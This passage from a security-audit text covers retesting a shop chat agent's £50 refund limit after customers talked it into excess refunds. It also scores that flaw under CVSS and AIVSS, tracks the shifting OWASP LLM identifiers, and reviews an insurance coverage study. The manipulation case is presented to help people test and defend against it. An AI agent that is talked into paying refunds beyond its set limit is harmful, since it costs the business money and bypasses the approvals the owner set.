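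The fix has to address the cause. If the £50 limit had existed only in the system prompt, moving it into the payment software would give the auditor something firmer to check than a reworded prompt. Rewording could easily reduce six successes in 300 tests to none, and the file would look complete even though the limit still existed only in the prompt. The retest should include a refund of £50.01, an old approval reused for a new order and, if the shop has decided that they break the rule, two £40 refunds on one order. It should also include some legitimate refunds.

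A retest shows that the safeguard worked on the day of the test. An auditor also wants to know whether it worked for the rest of the year, so they might pick 25 real refunds above £50 from the payment records and ask for the approval behind each one. The payment records are a better source for this sample than the approval records, which won't include refunds that nobody approved.

The limits in the last row cap the loss at £1,000 a day (20 refunds of £50). That figure is much more useful to a manager than "residual risk: low", and the auditor can verify both limits.

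Software can keep such records, but it tends to enforce the parts that are easy to check. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, which documents a sample tool from Amazon's cloud division, lists five items for every risk record: an OWASP identifier, the closest NIST subcategory, a sentence or two on the planned fix, the quality gate that stays open until the fix is in place, and references to any other standards. In strict mode, the tool blocks a developer's change if the OWASP identifier or NIST subcategory is missing. The list has no item for the retest or the remaining risk, so a team that uses it should add both.

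### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage this does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

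Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. If all three are 0, the score is 0. The other four terms describe the attack, and a higher value means an easier attack.

For the refund flaw, the attacker works over the internet (AV = 0.85), needs no special conditions (AC = 0.77), has to log in as a customer (PR = 0.62) and needs no action from anyone else (UI = 0.85). Exploitability is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84. The attacker can alter only payments on their own orders, so the loss of integrity is low (0.22) and the impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. The sum is 4.25, which rounds up to 4.3 and falls in the medium range of 4.0 to 6.9.

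The attack worked in only 2% of runs, and CVSS has no field for success rate. One analyst might argue that Attack Complexity (AC) is high because success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. This changes the AC value to 0.44 and reduces the score to 3.1, which is in the low range. Another analyst would reply that the attacker can try again, which seems the better argument for a chat window with no message limit. In either case, the success rate and the number of attempts belong in the report beside the score.

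The base score also doesn't measure financial loss. A refund of £80 and one of £8,000 would both score 4.3, unless the analyst decided that the larger one was a high loss of integrity. That would raise its score to 6.5, which is still medium. Companies need their own scale for business harm, and its rating can reasonably differ from the base score.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for the capabilities that agents add, such as acting without approval. AI Era's *OWASP* says AIVSS builds on CVSS 4.0 and had reached version 0.8 by spring 2026. The crosswalk that Guilherme Junior leads uses AIVSS to score each agentic risk twice, once for a supervised agent and once for an autonomous one, and reports that autonomy adds 1.79 points. An increase of that size would raise a flaw's score from 7.5 to about 9.3, and so its severity from high to critical.

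Scoring supervised and unsupervised agents separately makes sense, because the same injected instruction does less harm if a person reviews the agent's next step. But a company could lower its score by adding an approval button that staff press without reading, so before accepting the supervised score, an auditor should ask how often reviewers reject the agent's proposed actions.

AIVSS scores are also hard to compare with older ones. CVSS 4.0 replaced the formula above with a table of scores based on expert rankings, so the same flaw can score differently under the two versions even without considering autonomy. The shop would do best to report the CVSS and AIVSS scores separately and give the version of each.

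Muhammad and colleagues propose a more elaborate scheme. They drew on more than 1,200 incidents to sort failures into 29 groups. They score each group by likelihood and impact, then adjust the score for factors such as the setting and the applicable regulation. They also simulate how the score might vary, because a model's behaviour can change after retraining while its old score stays on file. Outdated scores are a real problem, but the shop can solve most of it by retesting whenever the model changes. The extra adjustments also give assessors more judgements to disagree about. The paper lists NIST's four functions correctly in one place and gives five different ones in another, so anyone using its links to regulations should check them first.

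### Identifiers that change meaning

OWASP numbers the LLM list by rank, so an identifier can refer to a different risk in each edition.

| Identifier | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
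| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Eight of the ten identifiers changed meaning between 2025 and 2026. Only LLM01, prompt injection, has meant the same thing in all three editions. As Respan notes, any control map, test suite or security questionnaire built on the 2025 identifiers now points to the wrong risks.

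Suppose the shop tested in 2025 whether customers could extract its system prompt, and filed the result under LLM07. In 2026 a corporate customer sends a questionnaire asking for evidence on LLM07, which now means misinformation. An employee mistakenly attaches the old file, and the customer's reviewer sees a passed test labelled LLM07, even though nobody has checked whether the assistant invents returns policies.

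Trends are also misleading when a code changes meaning. If the shop had twelve findings under LLM06 in 2025 and two in 2026, a chart would appear to show a big improvement, even though the 2025 findings were cases of excessive agency and the 2026 findings were ways of running up the shop's bill.

Even specialist sources sometimes give entries in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications the wrong number or omit the edition year. Cyber Security News covered the 2026 edition but listed Unbounded Consumption as LLM10, its number in 2025. AWS's checklist refers to the entries without a year.

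Auditors can avoid confusing risks across editions of the OWASP list by writing "LLM07:2026, Misinformation" in full, in the report and in every database field. Readers can use the name to catch a wrong number and the year to find the right definition if the risk's scope has changed, as it did when OWASP widened System Prompt Leakage into Hidden Context Exposure. OWASP could prevent most of this confusion by giving each risk a permanent identifier and publishing the rank separately. MITRE already does this for weaknesses, so CWE-1427 will keep its meaning when the ranking changes.

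### Banks and insurers

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes an AI governance framework for banks and similar firms. Its reference page for the agentic list by Sotiropoulos and colleagues links to six of the ten entries (ASI01, ASI04, ASI05, ASI06, ASI07 and ASI09). The page doesn't link to the entries on tool misuse, identity abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents.

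Those four risks seem very relevant to a bank, particularly identity abuse. But FINOS may address the same risks under its own headings, so a missing link doesn't prove that there is no safeguard. An auditor should ask the bank about all four.

Insurers use attack lists for a different purpose, which is to decide which losses they will pay for. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats, many of them from OWASP and MITRE, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material. In 969 of them, the insurer had no visible position. This is how the other 461 divided:

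| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer says it covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| The policy excludes it | 91 | 19.7% |

The first figure is an upper bound because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might be narrower. The 55 threats also overlap. For instance, direct and indirect prompt injection are separate entries, although the researchers say they almost always occur together for insurance purposes.

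The unclear cases could affect whether the shop's insurer pays a claim. Many cyber insurance policies cover unauthorised access to a computer system. If a customer talks the agent into paying out refunds, the insurer could argue that the access was authorised because the customer was allowed to use the chat window. An OWASP identifier in the incident report wouldn't settle the argument, because coverage depends on the policy's wording.

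Insurance products differ widely in the threats they cover. Leung and colleagues coded one from AIUC, a specialist AI insurer, as covering 44 of the 55 threats, while an exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley rules out 39. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. This gives companies a financial reason to have an audit and gives the insurer a reason to care whether the audit predicts losses. But AIUC also benefits when more companies adopt its standard, so its audits will be more convincing once it can publish claims data to support them.

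None of the 26 insurance products clearly covers or excludes the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Leung and colleagues argue that a company should first redesign such a system to remove one of the three, and that insurers should ask about the combination before offering cover. This is sensible, because a company that can prevent a leak by removing its assistant's email tool should do that instead of buying insurance against the leak.

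### Whether adoption reduces incidents

The usual argument for adopting a framework is that a company that looks for more kinds of failure will prevent more of them. This is plausible, but it does not show that companies with a framework have fewer incidents. Muhammad and colleagues cite two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report benefits after organisations implemented ISO/IEC 42001. These benefits include resilience, reputation and customer trust, none of which measures how often incidents occur.

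A before-and-after count of incidents could mislead, because better logging uncovers ones that a company used to miss. Companies that volunteer for audits were probably more careful to begin with, which would make the audits look more effective than they are. A fair comparison would need similar companies with similar agents, some using the framework and some not, and the same method of finding incidents in both groups.

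Insurers may eventually be in the best position to make that comparison, because they learn about losses that companies never publish. They would have to record which standard and edition each customer followed and how much authority its agents had. Leung and colleagues worked from what insurers advertise, so their matrix shows which threats insurers say they will cover, but not which safeguards reduce claims.
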